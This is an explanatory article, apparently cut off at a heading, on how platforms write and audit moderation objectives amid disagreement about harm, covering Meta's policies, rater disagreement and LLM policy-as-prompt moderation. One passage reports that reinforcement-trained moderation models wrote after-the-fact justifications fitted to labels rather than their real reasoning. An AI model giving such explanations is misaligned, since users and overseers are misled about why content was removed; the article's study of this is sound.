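# How platforms write and audit content moderation objectives when people disagree about harm

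## What a moderation objective is and why people disagree about harm

Content moderation is how an online platform enforces rules about what its users may post. A large platform receives far more posts than its staff could read, so it leaves most of the work to software. Engineers build that software to maximize or minimize some quantity, called its objective. A removal system might maximize the amount of harm taken down per hour of human review. A feed might rank posts by a weighted sum of predicted likes, replies and complaints, and show the highest-scoring posts first.

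An objective is different from its intended outcome, which is what the platform wrote the objective to achieve. Suppose a platform wants abuse to drive fewer people away. Few people say why they leave, and many targets of abuse just stop posting, so the platform counts something easier, such as how often users see posts that break its harassment rule. That count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for an outcome that is hard to measure. If engineers then build the system to reduce the count, the proxy becomes the objective. Someone had to define harassment before it could be counted and decide how bad it is compared with everything else reviewers might look at, and people disagree about both the definition and the severity.

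### One post, from upload to report

Suppose a speaker in a video says that a vaccine causes infertility, and the platform's written policy bans false health claims likely to lead to injury. *How enforcement technology works* (2022), published by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, describes how its systems handle a post. A model called a classifier first estimates the probability that the post violates a given policy. A separate system then uses that estimate to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers.

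Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) extended automatic removal to all types of violation, but only when a violation is extremely likely. Meta queues less certain cases for human review and orders them by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. The reviewers' decisions then become training data for the classifier, so one reviewer's reading of the policy affects the scores of later posts. If the video stays up, a ranking system sets its place in each user's feed.

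Some months later, the video becomes part of the statistics in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). For each policy, the report and its companion pages give prevalence (the share of all views that went to violating content), the amount of content Meta acted on, the share of that content Meta found before any user complained, and the appeals and restorations. Meta now also publishes precision, the share of removed posts that did violate the policy. At the end of the first half of 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

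Meta has been replacing human reviewers with AI systems, which employees told the *Guardian* often miss nuance, particularly outside English (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Such a comparison requires people to decide the correct answer for every test post. To measure precision, Meta may have two people label the same post and ask a third to break the tie if they differ (Meta, *Precision metric*). This produces a usable label, but the published number doesn't show the disagreement.

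Platforms can do more than remove posts. Since 2016, Meta has called its strategy "remove, reduce, inform". Reducing a post means ranking it lower in the feed so that fewer people see it, which Meta does to content that it considers problematic but that breaks no rule. Informing means leaving the post in place and adding a label or context. A platform that uses all three actions needs more than one boundary, because it must also specify which permitted posts should reach fewer people.

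### Facts, readings and values

Two people who want different things done about the vaccine video may disagree about its effects, such as whether it causes injury. That is a factual question, and evidence can help answer it. Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, cite research in Britain and the United States in which exposure to misinformation, compared with factual information, lowered people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine by more than six percentage points. That research measured intentions, not illness, but longer studies could follow people to see whether they became ill. More data could settle this kind of dispute, at least for a type of content. The effect of a single post will usually be too small and too mixed up with other influences to trace.

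They may instead agree about the effects and disagree about whether the video fits the rule, perhaps because the speaker only asks why nobody will discuss infertility. Interpretive disagreements like this also reach the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's hardest decisions. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Board found that a deepfake of a British local politician contained hate speech against refugees, and it overturned Meta's decision to leave the video on Facebook. Measuring the video's effects on viewers would not have settled whether it was hate speech. Context, a sharper rule or a set of precedents can help with such cases, but somebody still has to choose an interpretation.

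Finally, people may agree on the facts and the reading but differ over whether the harm outweighs the lost speech. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, tried to isolate this disagreement about values. They showed 1,120 American Democrats and Republicans two political headlines each, one congenial to each party, and told them that fact-checkers had established that both were false. Democrats said the platform should remove the headline in 69% of cases, compared with 34% for Republicans. When asked about censorship, 29% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans said that removal would qualify.

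Despite the instruction, respondents still rated a fifth of the headlines as accurate. Appel and colleagues therefore looked only at people who accepted that a headline was false, and Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed. Party advantage explains a little of this gap. Democrats would remove 75% of the false headlines that suited Republicans and 64% of those that suited Democrats, while Republicans treated the two alike. Better fact-checking would not close a gap like this. Evidence about harm might close some of it, because the experiment told respondents the headlines were false but left them to judge how harmful they were. The preferences could also change, since people may have picked them up from party leaders, who can change their positions. But where people weigh the same known harm differently against the same loss of speech, further measurement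 cannot determine who is right.

### How large the disagreement is

Kozyreva and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge invented cases whose features vary at random, to measure how much each feature affects their judgement. In late 2021 they gave 2,564 Americans 16 cases each and collected 40,845 evaluations. Every case described an account that had posted misinformation on one of four topics. The cases varied in who held the account, how many followers it had, its record of past offences and the consequences of the posts.

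Respondents chose removal in most cases on every topic, from 58% for climate change denial through 66% for antivaccination claims and 69% for election denial to 71% for Holocaust denial. Changing the consequences from none to severe raised the chance of removal by nine percentage points and the chance of account suspension by 19. A repeated offence raised the chance of removal by four points and of suspension by 17. Republicans split almost evenly on most topics and mostly left climate change denial up. Holocaust denial was the only topic on which a majority in each party group chose removal. The party gap remained among respondents with accurate beliefs about the topic, consistent with Appel and colleagues' findings. Yet Democrats, Republicans and independents reacted similarly to most features of a case. They disagreed much less about what makes a post worse than about how bad it must be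 before a platform should act.

That experiment told people that the posts were false or misleading and what they had led to, but moderators seldom know what a post has led to. *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (Atreja, Hemphill and Resnick, 2023) used 368 real news articles. Each was rated by 54 American crowd workers, a third of them liberal, a third conservative and a third neither, who had to search for outside evidence before saying which actions they wanted. A majority wanted a label on 104 articles, reduced distribution on 70 and removal on 12, and only one of those 12 removals had the support of more than 70% of raters. On 146 articles, between 30% and 70% of raters wanted a label, so a platform would have displeased a large minority whether or not it added one.

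These lower figures do not contradict the conjoint experiment, because journalists had judged about half of the articles to be hardly misleading. Liberals and conservatives wanted action on about the same number of articles, but each side wanted more action against the other side's sources. Politics explained only part of the disagreement. On labelling or demotion, an average of 18% to 20% of liberals disagreed with the liberal majority, and more than 20% of conservatives disagreed with the conservative majority.

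*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examines moderators' actual decisions rather than survey answers about what people would do. It uses 4.3 million moderation log entries from Reddit, where volunteers moderate each community, or subreddit. The entries cover five years, up to November 2022, and come from 24 mostly political subreddits that had chosen to publish their logs. The paper counts a case as disputed if one moderator approved a comment and another removed it, and reports that one case in seven was disputed.

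The one-in-seven figure is a share of moderation actions (578,251 of 4,272,178, or 13.54%). A disputed comment has at least two actions, so by the study's totals fewer than 8% of the 3.7 million comments can have been in dispute. Many of the disputes also have little to do with values. Automated moderators on Reddit often work from lists of forbidden words, and one of them removed a harmless comment by a self-described "europoor" because the word was on its racism list. Alipour and colleagues put the share of disputes involving a bot at 46% by one count, and by another find that 87% began with a bot and ended with a person. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but under either one, a good part of the disputed actions come from people correcting a crude filter.

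The logs are also biased in the other direction, because most comments received a single action and nobody knows whether a second moderator would have agreed with it. When moderators did contradict each other, they often disagreed about intent, as with trolling, which made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of the rest. Intent is hard to judge from the text of a comment. Given the comment and the community's rules, the language model Llama 70B scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and 0.51 on disputes between humans. Guessing would score about 0.5. Much stronger models exist now, but they would be scored against the same labels, which record the decision of whichever moderator acted last.

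People disagree about some content less than they think. *Illusory interparty disagreement*, a conjoint experiment with 3,357 Americans in December 2023, found that Democrats and Republicans agree on which hate speech platforms should remove but don't know that they agree. Contested harm is therefore only part of what platforms moderate, and the size of that part depends heavily on the topic. The term means content on which informed people disagree about the damage, the definition or the trade-off with speech.

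### What would count as success

Professionals have no agreed target either. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) reports on workshops held in mid-2022 with 33 people who had worked on moderation in technology companies, universities and non-profit organisations. Del Harvey, who had run trust and safety at Twitter, said one of the biggest obstacles was that "there actually isn't a real definition" of successful moderation at scale. The participants did agree that moderation should be principled, consistent, contextual, proactive, transparent and accountable, but most of those words describe how a platform should make decisions, not what it should achieve. Even "harassment" had no common meaning. The researcher Casey Fiesler pointed out that feminists define it very differently from supporters of Gamergate, an online campaign whose targets were largely women in the games industry.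 Participants also complained that companies optimise numbers instead of outcomes, which is to be expected if nobody has defined the outcome. Blackwell recruited partly from her own contacts, and the group was largely Western, so a broader group might well have disagreed more.

Mike Masnick, the editor of the technology site Techdirt, thinks the problem is more than a missing definition. *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem* argues that moderation at scale "will always end up frustrating very large segments of the population". The name alludes to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting systems, but Masnick's argument is informal, not a proof. Most people whose posts are removed will object, and a platform that moderates nothing will lose other users to spam and abuse. Decisions also depend on judgement and context, which general rules cannot capture. When Masnick had moderation specialists at a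 conference decide eight cases, they did not agree unanimously on any of them. Even a system that is right 99.9% of the time would make 350,000 mistakes a day on the 350 million photos uploaded daily to Facebook, and any journalist could find some of them.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reported that less than 0.1% of hundreds of billions of posts were wrongly removed in one quarter of 2025, which could still mean hundreds of millions of wrongful removals. In the autumn of 2026, Meta's platforms restricted the campaign of Brazil's president Lula, the American protest coalition No Kings and a Senate candidate in Florida, and Meta blamed errors in its systems each time (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*).

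Masnick's point about scale would hold even if everyone accepted the rules, and his point about judgement applies even among specialists in a single room. Together they make a strong case that no objective will satisfy everybody. Some objectives still leave fewer people unhappy than others, and Masnick himself says that companies can do better. In the data of Atreja and colleagues, acting whenever a simple majority wants action produces less total disagreement than a higher or lower threshold. A supermajority rule may still be worth the extra disagreement to a platform that fears wrongful removals more than missed harm.

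People also see some procedures as more legitimate than others, even when they dislike the result. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 Americans to imagine that various decision-makers had each just made a decision they disagreed with, and to rate the legitimacy of each on a seven-point scale. Panels of experts in the subject averaged about 4.2. A computer algorithm scored 1.2 points lower, and the head of the company scored 1.4 points lower, the same as a coin flip. Juries of ordinary people could match the experts if they were large, had passed a test of news knowledge and discussed the case. Neither perceived legitimacy nor accuracy guarantees the other. One of Blackwell's participants said that better detection often doesn't improve people's opinion of the decisions, and that a platform has to work on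 both.

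## Writing a disputed harm as a policy that people and models can apply

A platform that wants no hate on its service still has to tell thousands of reviewers what to do with a particular post. *Hateful Conduct*, Meta's policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, starts from Meta's belief that people speak and connect more freely when they don't feel attacked for who they are. To give reviewers something they can look for, Meta defines hateful conduct as a direct attack on people, rather than on concepts or institutions, on the basis of a protected characteristic. The ten protected characteristics are sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, race, ethnicity, caste, national origin, religion, disability and serious disease. Users may therefore usually insult a religion but not its followers. Meta protects migrants and refugees only against the most severe attacks, and it allows criticism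 of immigration policy.

The policy lists forms of attack in two tiers. The more severe tier includes comparing people to insects or microbes, calling a group violent criminals, denying the Holocaust and using slurs against people. The other tier covers calls for exclusion, insults about character or intelligence, and some kinds of cursing. Many entries include examples, such as "No X allowed!" for exclusion. Exceptions include satire and repeating a slur to condemn it. A few rules apply only when Meta has context beyond the post itself. For example, an attack on a religion's beliefs violates the policy if it is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm, intimidation or discrimination against believers. Meta judges this partly by whether an election or a conflict has raised tension.

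Spelling all this out takes a lot of words. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 26,298 words in Meta's content policies and 3,014 in those of the smaller network Bluesky. Meta has long given its reviewers nonpublic guidelines as well, according to Platformer's *Inside Meta’s dehumanizing new speech policies for trans people*.

*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) explains why platform policies are detailed. Most decisions on a large platform fall to frontline reviewers, who are mostly not allowed to use discretion, and to models that predict what those reviewers would decide. Policy writers therefore aim for "black and white codes" that any two people would apply alike, and they add clauses as new edge cases turn up. They also tell reviewers when to escalate a post to specialists with a broader understanding of the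 platform's goals. Escalation is slow, so specialists see only a tiny fraction of posts.

### A reclaimed slur under a rule and under a standard

Lawyers call a black-and-white provision a rule, or a bright line, and contrast it with a standard. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive carefully is a standard. Officers with the same radar reading will agree about whether a driver broke the speed limit, even if the driver was rushing to a hospital. They will agree less often about whether the driver was careless, but the standard lets them take the emergency into account.

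Meta considers context when it moderates slurs in ordinary posts, but not in ads. In ordinary posts, people may use slurs "self-referentially or in an empowering way" if their intention is clear. Meta's advertising policy forbids slurs "in any context".

The Oversight Board's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* concerns an Instagram post from May 2024. A queer, trans drag performer shared a video of their show, thanked the people who had helped, and described themselves with a form of the "f-slur", an insult for gay men. If the performer had paid to run the post as an advertisement, the bright line would have decided the case. Reviewers need only the list of slurs to apply it, so they would all reach the same decision, but they would also make that decision if a stranger had used the word to attack the performer. Under the standard, the post should have stayed up because the performer used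 the word about themselves and in a positive way. Meta removed the post and restored it only after the Board raised the appeal. The performer had told the Board that the post helped them get bookings.

Moderators can also disagree about the same post. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) overturned the removal of an Instagram post that contained Arabic slurs but fell under the exception. According to the text of the decision on CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, five moderators, all fluent in Arabic, had reviewed the post in turn. The third restored it, the fourth removed it again and the fifth upheld the removal. Meta said the removals were based on the slurs in the pictures, so some of the moderators seem to have treated a standard as a ban on words.

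Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes five more posts that the company removed and then restored. In two of them, a drag queen speaking Greek and a gay man speaking Turkish applied slurs to themselves. The other three are less clearly "self-referential". In one, a user in Ecuador called another user "cholo", a historically derogatory word for indigenous and mestizo people that some now embrace. Another, a video from India, told the story of a nineteenth-century revolutionary whose name included a caste slur.

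Policy writers could replace the standard with a more detailed rule, such as allowing a slur only when speakers apply it to themselves. Reviewers would probably apply this rule more consistently. It would protect the drag performer's caption, but not the comment from Ecuador or the history video. In another decision, the Oversight Board referred to Meta's "repeated errors" with this exception. But the Board takes these summary cases from mistakes Meta has already admitted, so they don't show how often reviewers get the exception right.

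### How Meta moved the line in January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and rewrote much of it. The table compares the February 2024 text with the rewritten version.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the policy | Hate speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion" and may promote offline violence | No such sentence |
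| Mental illness | Ban on calling people mentally ill on the basis of any protected characteristic | Same ban, with an exception for allegations "based on gender or sexual orientation" |
| People as objects | Ban on comparing women to household objects or property, and on calling transgender or non-binary people "it" | No such entries |
| Exclusion by gender | Exception for health and support groups | More exceptions, including toilets, sports, specific schools, and arguments for limits on military, police and teaching jobs |
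| Contempt | Ban on statements such as "I hate" or "I don't respect" a protected group | The list of banned expressions keeps only those suggesting that the target causes sickness |

Meta now lets users call gay people mentally ill for being gay, but doesn't let them say the same of Catholics for being Catholic. The company made a few rules stricter. For example, its ban on political exclusion now also covers arguments for imprisoning a group.

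Some early accounts overstated the changes. Tech Policy Press listed an exemption for attacks on groups "representing less than half of a group" as new, but the February 2024 text already had one. Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, wrote that Meta had removed every mention of offline violence, but one remains in its definition of harmful stereotypes. Meta also kept its ban on comparing Black people to farm equipment but moved it to another list, as The Independent pointed out. Speech that matches a deleted example may still fall under a broader ban, because most of Meta's lists are open-ended.

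Joel Kaplan, Meta's policy chief, said the company was dropping restrictions on often-debated political topics such as immigration and gender. Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025) quotes a post in which he objected that people could say things on television or in Congress that Meta's platforms forbade. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, argued that complex systems make mistakes, and that wrongly censoring even 1% of posts would affect millions of people. FIRE, an American free-speech group, welcomed Meta's recognition of such problems but was unsure that the company's plans would work. It argued that users who think a platform is biased leave for smaller ones where most people agree with them, and become more extreme there.

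Kaplan's argument about the value of political speech is a reason to allow insults in political debate. It doesn't explain why the exception for allegations of mental illness covers gender and sexual orientation but not religion, which politicians also argue about. Zuckerberg's argument, which is about errors, supports simpler rules or a higher threshold for removal (which Meta also changed) more than it supports any particular exception.

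Critics objected to both the permissions and the choice of groups. GLAAD, an LGBTQ media advocacy organisation, said the changes abandoned the norms of content moderation and would make Meta's platforms unsafe. The digital-rights group EFF, which had first responded to Meta's announcement before seeing the new text, said the changes fitted Facebook's record of silencing people who were already marginalised. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the sentence about intimidation and offline violence was gone. That sentence had connected the policy to outcomes that people could at least try to measure. The remaining stated aim is to keep people from feeling attacked, but Meta now permits some of the statements most likely to make gay and transgender people feel attacked.

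### From labelled examples to a written prompt

A classifier trained only on posts and their past labels doesn't change when Meta edits its policy. It will keep giving high scores to newly permitted insults until engineers collect new labels and retrain it. According to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), policy staff at Meta label a few hundred examples to set the standard, then spend about two months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Collecting a few thousand good labels usually takes several months.

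A large language model can instead receive the policy as part of its input, an approach called policy-as-prompt moderation. Liu and colleagues set it up as follows. The input *q* joins three pieces of text: an instruction *I* (decide whether this post breaks the policy), the policy *P* and the content *C*. The model estimates the probability *p* that the content violates the policy, and the system flags the post if *p* reaches a threshold *τ*:

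*q* = (*I*, *P*, *C*)

*p* = Pr(violation | *q*)

flag the post if *p* ≥ *τ*

If a platform changes the policy *P*, the model's estimate *p* for the same post can change at once, without retraining. Engineers choose the threshold separately from the policy text, by testing the model on labelled posts, so the whole prompt doesn't show how sure the system must be before it acts. The content can include more than the post. The team's example prompt also includes the account's name, biography, country and recent posts, which might help with a reclaimed slur, since its meaning often depends on who is speaking.

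Meta's researchers still needed labeled examples, but far fewer. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, often did as well with a few hundred examples as conventionally trained models did with tens of thousands. But when the team rewarded only the right final label, the models' written reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and the models increasingly wrote justifications to fit the label instead of reasoning from the post. If a platform shows users such an explanation, it may not be the real reason the system removed their post.

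### Training a model to follow any policy it receives

A language model may also ignore the policy in its prompt and rely on a general idea of hate speech. On most posts nobody would notice, because both give the same answer. To try to prevent this, Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE, a small model from the company Zentropi, on sets of policies that contradict each other. Suppose one policy bans any demeaning generalisation about a nationality and another bans only threats of violence. A post that calls a nation's people lazy violates the first policy but not the second, so the training data would include it with both labels. A model that has memorised one label for such posts will get one of the two cases wrong, so it has to use the policy text to get both right.

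The team worked on seven subjects, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales. For each, they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions. For some subjects, they also made three to five variants of each version with small edits, such as dropping one group from the protected list, for a total of roughly 15 to 25 policies per subject.

This training works only if each policy gives a clear answer for each post. Otherwise the model can do well by guessing what the writers probably meant. To find unclear wording, the team used a method they call binocular labelling. They wrote a policy, had a language model rephrase it without changing its meaning, and had an AI labelling tool apply both versions to the same posts. Where the labels differed, the wording was probably ambiguous, so people reviewed those posts and revised the policy. They repeated this until the two sets of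 labels matched with an F1 score above 0.9 (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1). The paper defines a clear policy as one on which human readers agree this closely, but the procedure compares two runs of the same AI tool, so it would miss an ambiguity that the tool resolved the same way both times.

On hate speech posts and policies that the team had kept out of training, CoPE reached an F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.87 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. On Ethos, an outside hate speech dataset, both scored 0.84. CoPE's lowest score was 0.73, on harassment, where GPT-4o scored 0.30. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the stronger result is that a model small enough for one consumer graphics card could do this well. The paper doesn't compare CoPE with the same base model without the contradictory training, so it is hard to know how much that training contributed. All the tests were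 in English.

The team also excluded from its policies anything that required a reader to check facts or infer an author's intent. Meta's exception for reclaimed slurs depends on the speaker's intent, so CoPE's scores are a poor guide to how well it would apply that exception.

### Testing whether models follow the text

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether AI systems could tell reclaimed uses of slurs from derogatory ones in 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five members of the affected communities had labelled each post. They tested four general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o, and four systems built for moderation or safety, with Google's older Perspective API for comparison. They measured agreement with the majority of annotators by Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The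 systems scored between -0.10 and 0.30 across the three slurs, and nearly all scored below zero on the N-word. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have achieved that accuracy. Only two systems did better, both with added definitions. WildGuard, a safety model designed for requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

The researchers then gave the models explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. This improved F1 for four systems and lowered it for two, while two others couldn't take new definitions. The clearest effect was on the models' explanations, where words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie", became common. "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most distinctive word in explanations of why a use of the N-word was *derogatory*. Chance and Chang conclude that the definitions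 changed how models justified decisions more than how they made them.

That comparison is less well supported than the findings it compares, because vocabulary and correct labels have no common scale and the labels did improve for four systems. When the researchers told Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was not a violation, its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, largely because it became more lenient in general. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones.

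The two prompts differed in more than their definitions. The annotators had answered on the assumption that the author belonged to the community in question, but only the longer prompt included this assumption. Some of the poor agreement under the short prompt may therefore come from the missing information, and some of the later improvement from supplying it. A moderator on a real platform often lacks that information as well. The language models were about two years old, and newer ones might do better.

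Majumdar and colleagues used much newer models and a real platform's policy. They collected 4,000 Bluesky posts: 1,000 at random, 1,000 that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, 1,000 similar posts that it hadn't, and 1,000 from established organisations. Two of the researchers labelled each post and a third settled disagreements. Models then judged the posts. Some prompts contained the policy, at varying levels of detail, and others contained previous Bluesky decisions, ten for each type of harm, along with ten safe posts. They compare the first method to civil law, which relies on written codes, and the second to common law, which relies on precedents.

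On the random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with the best set of examples, while Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. Only 2.7% of the random posts, or about 27, were harmful, so the difference between 0.60 and 0.59 is too small to be meaningful. The gap between Gemini and Bluesky's system is larger but is also based on few cases. Bluesky's system caught about three of the 27 harmful posts and had no false alarms. Gemini caught about 18, missed about nine, and wrongly flagged at least about as many harmless posts as it missed harmful ones. With the leading commercial models, using examples cost about three times as much as using instructions. The examples may also have carried over Bluesky's labelling mistakes, since the researchers judged 16% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled harmful to be safe.

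Models flagged far more posts than people did when the policy gave only short descriptions of each type of harm. Adding specific rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%. This is better evidence than the slur audit that models respond to policy text, although most of these posts were probably easier to judge.

Even a detailed policy left room for different interpretations. The researchers asked two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, to quote the parts of the policy that supported each decision. The models tended to quote the same rules when they agreed and different rules when they disagreed. When Gemma called a post rude and Qwen called it safe, Gemma more often quoted the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions. The models may have picked these quotations after the fact to justify their decisions, as Liu and colleagues found with their own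 models. But two of the researchers also reviewed the disputed posts, and they agreed on the better decision in only 40% of the rude-or-safe cases.

### What a prompt leaves out

Chakrabarti and colleagues find policy-as-prompt attractive because it turns a machine-learning problem into a writing problem. A team can try several wordings on real posts before adopting one, and a small community can enforce its own rules without building a classifier. If the platform publishes the prompt, users can see the criteria and argue about them. But the technology doesn't require platforms to publish their prompts, and Meta already keeps its detailed guidelines private.

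In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue that moderation is more than applying a text, though they accept that editing a sentence is easier than retraining a model. Moderators discuss hard cases, users appeal, and a community's understanding of its own rules changes as a result. A model that applies a fixed prompt does none of this. On a volunteer-run forum, the moderators would also get less practice at judging posts, and might start to write rules that suit the model instead of the members. A platform also doesn't fully control how the model applies its policy, because the company that built the model has usually given it instructions that take priority over the platform's prompt. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist people's decisions, because a model cannot take responsibility for what it decides.

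Their paper makes its argument without an experiment, and how much it counts against policy-as-prompt depends on whom the model replaces. Frontline reviewers at a large company have little discretion and don't deliberate, so replacing them with a model loses less than replacing a forum's volunteers. The Arabic post went through five human reviews and still came down. Meta restored it after a further internal review, before the Oversight Board selected the case. A platform can keep appeals and escalation whichever model makes the first decision, but they take staff and time, and a company that adopts a model to save on reviewers may be tempted to cut them as well.

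## Turning disagreement among raters into training labels

Engineers train a classifier on the text of posts that people have labelled, for example with 1 for a violation and 0 for an allowed post. Training adjusts the model until its predictions come close to the labels. Even a model that is given the policy in its prompt needs some labelled posts for testing. Several people usually rate each post, and if they disagree, someone has to decide the label.

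*When Annotators Disagree* describes a common industry practice of combining ratings, either by majority vote or by keeping the proportion of votes, to reduce the effect of raters' errors. This makes sense if every post has a right answer that some raters missed. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that raters also disagree because a question is subjective or has several plausible answers, and that discarding this variation damages every stage, from the data to the final evaluation.

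### A three-to-two split

Suppose five raters judge whether a comment calling a town's migrants freeloaders is toxic, a loose term researchers use for hateful, abusive or otherwise unwelcome comments. Three call it toxic and two don't.

Under majority vote, a comment that three of five raters call toxic gets the label 1, the same as a comment that all five call toxic. If the training data contain a hundred similar comments with the same three-to-two split, all of them get the label 1, and a well-trained model will assign the next one a probability of toxicity close to 1. The label also depends heavily on who rates the comment. If 60% of all possible raters would call it toxic, about 32% of randomly chosen panels of five would still have a majority voting "not toxic".

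A soft label keeps the proportion of votes, here 0.6. Training usually penalises a prediction *p* by its cross-entropy with the label:

penalty = −0.6 ln *p* − 0.4 ln(1 − *p*)

The penalty is smallest at *p* = 0.6, so the model learns to predict how people would split. The platform still has to leave the comment up or take it down. The comment is taken down if the platform removes everything that scores above 0.5, but stays up if the threshold is 0.7.

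Neither kind of label records who voted which way. Suppose two of the five raters have been targets of online harassment and both called the comment toxic, while only one of the other three did. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people and found a difference in this direction: people who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic, and so were LGBTQ people and young adults. Five raters are far too few to estimate how each group would vote. But if the same rates held generally, a panel of five with *h* targets of harassment would on average produce this result:

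share voting "toxic" = (*h* + (5 − *h*)/3) / 5

| Method | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | Remove |
| Soft label, removal above 0.5 | 0.60 | Remove |
| Soft label, removal above 0.7 | 0.60 | Keep |
| Panel of four targets and one other, removal above 0.5 | 0.87 | Remove |
| Panel of one target and four others, removal above 0.5 | 0.47 | Keep |

The original panel included two people who had been harassed. Replacing one of them with someone who has never been harassed is enough to keep the comment up.

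### Telling noise from stable disagreement

Some of the five votes may be mistakes, made because a rater misread the comment, pressed the wrong key or was undecided. Asking the same rater again might reveal this, though asking more people won't. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends such checks particularly for subjective questions, because each rater should answer consistently even when raters disagree with each other.

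Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, turned this idea into a calculation. They define a rater's primary label as the one the rater would give most often if they judged the same post many times without remembering their earlier answers. Let *p* be the chance that any one answer differs from the primary label, and let *r* be the share of repeated questions on which raters contradict themselves. A contradiction happens when exactly one of the two answers is off, so:

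*r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

*p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2

The team applied this to a public dataset from Jigsaw, a Google unit, in which four to ten people rated each of 1.8 million comments and some rated the same comment more than once. On comments with splits of around six to four, raters contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which makes *p* about 0.18. Random errors pull a split towards fifty-fifty, so removing them makes it more lopsided. If a share *s* of raters said "toxic", the estimated share whose primary label is "toxic" is

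*s*\* = (*s* − *p*) / (1 − 2*p*)

For the three-to-two comment, *s* is 0.6 and *s*\* is about 0.65, so most of the disagreement remains after the correction. If raters had contradicted themselves 48% of the time, *p* would have been 0.4, the whole minority vote could have been noise, and majority vote would have discarded no real disagreement. The correction is an average over comments with similar splits, so it cannot show which of the five raters made a mistake. When Gordon and colleagues tried it on 577 comments that some raters had judged at least three times, it closed only about a quarter of the gap between accuracy measured on single answers and accuracy measured on raters' most frequent answers.

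Many datasets contain no repeated ratings, but researchers can still look for patterns that random mistakes would not produce, such as disagreement that follows nationality. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) compared hate speech labels from several English-speaking countries. Agreement between countries was 2.62 standard deviations lower than the average agreement between random groups of the same raters.

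For *ToxiREX* (2026), raters reviewed their own labels while seeing the other raters' choices, and separated errors from other sources of disagreement. They often found the sources hard to classify because one disagreement leads to another. For example, two people who disagree about what a comment implies will probably also disagree on later questions about that implication. Seeing the other answers may also have led some raters to "correct" opinions they really held.

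### Why stable disagreement caps accuracy

Suppose the 65–35 estimate is right for the comment about migrants. If a classifier labels the comment toxic, 35% of people will disagree, and if it labels the comment harmless, 65% will. No improvement in the model can get disagreement below 35%. A model trained on soft labels has the same problem, because even if it predicts the split perfectly, the platform must still choose one action.

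To find this limit for a whole dataset, Gordon and colleagues imagined an oracle, a classifier that always returns the majority's answer, and scored it against the primary labels of individual raters. One of their measures was ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic example above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The oracle scores 1 against majority labels by definition, but it scored 0.73 against individual raters on the Jigsaw data. On comments the oracle labeled toxic, 77% of raters' primary labels were also "toxic". But only 49% of all primary "toxic" labels were on comments that the majority also called toxic, so a person who firmly considered a comment toxic was outvoted about half the time. A real model that scored 0.97 in the usual test also fell to 0.73.

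The accuracy limit was lower for judging the credibility of articles (63%) and higher for rating adult content (80%). It was higher still on tasks with clearer answers, at 91% for naming the object in a photograph and 99.7% for choosing the intended meaning of an ambiguous word.

These limits apply to a model's agreement with individual people, not to how well it can reproduce the decisions of a platform's policy team, if the platform treats those decisions as correct. More precise definitions may also make raters agree more, but people who receive them may suppress their real views to give the "right" answer, according to *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media*, a 2021 article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. A platform wants reviewers who enforce its rules to set aside their own views in this way. Their labels will then be more consistent, but the platform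 can't use them to estimate how many users would object to a decision.

### Modelling each rater

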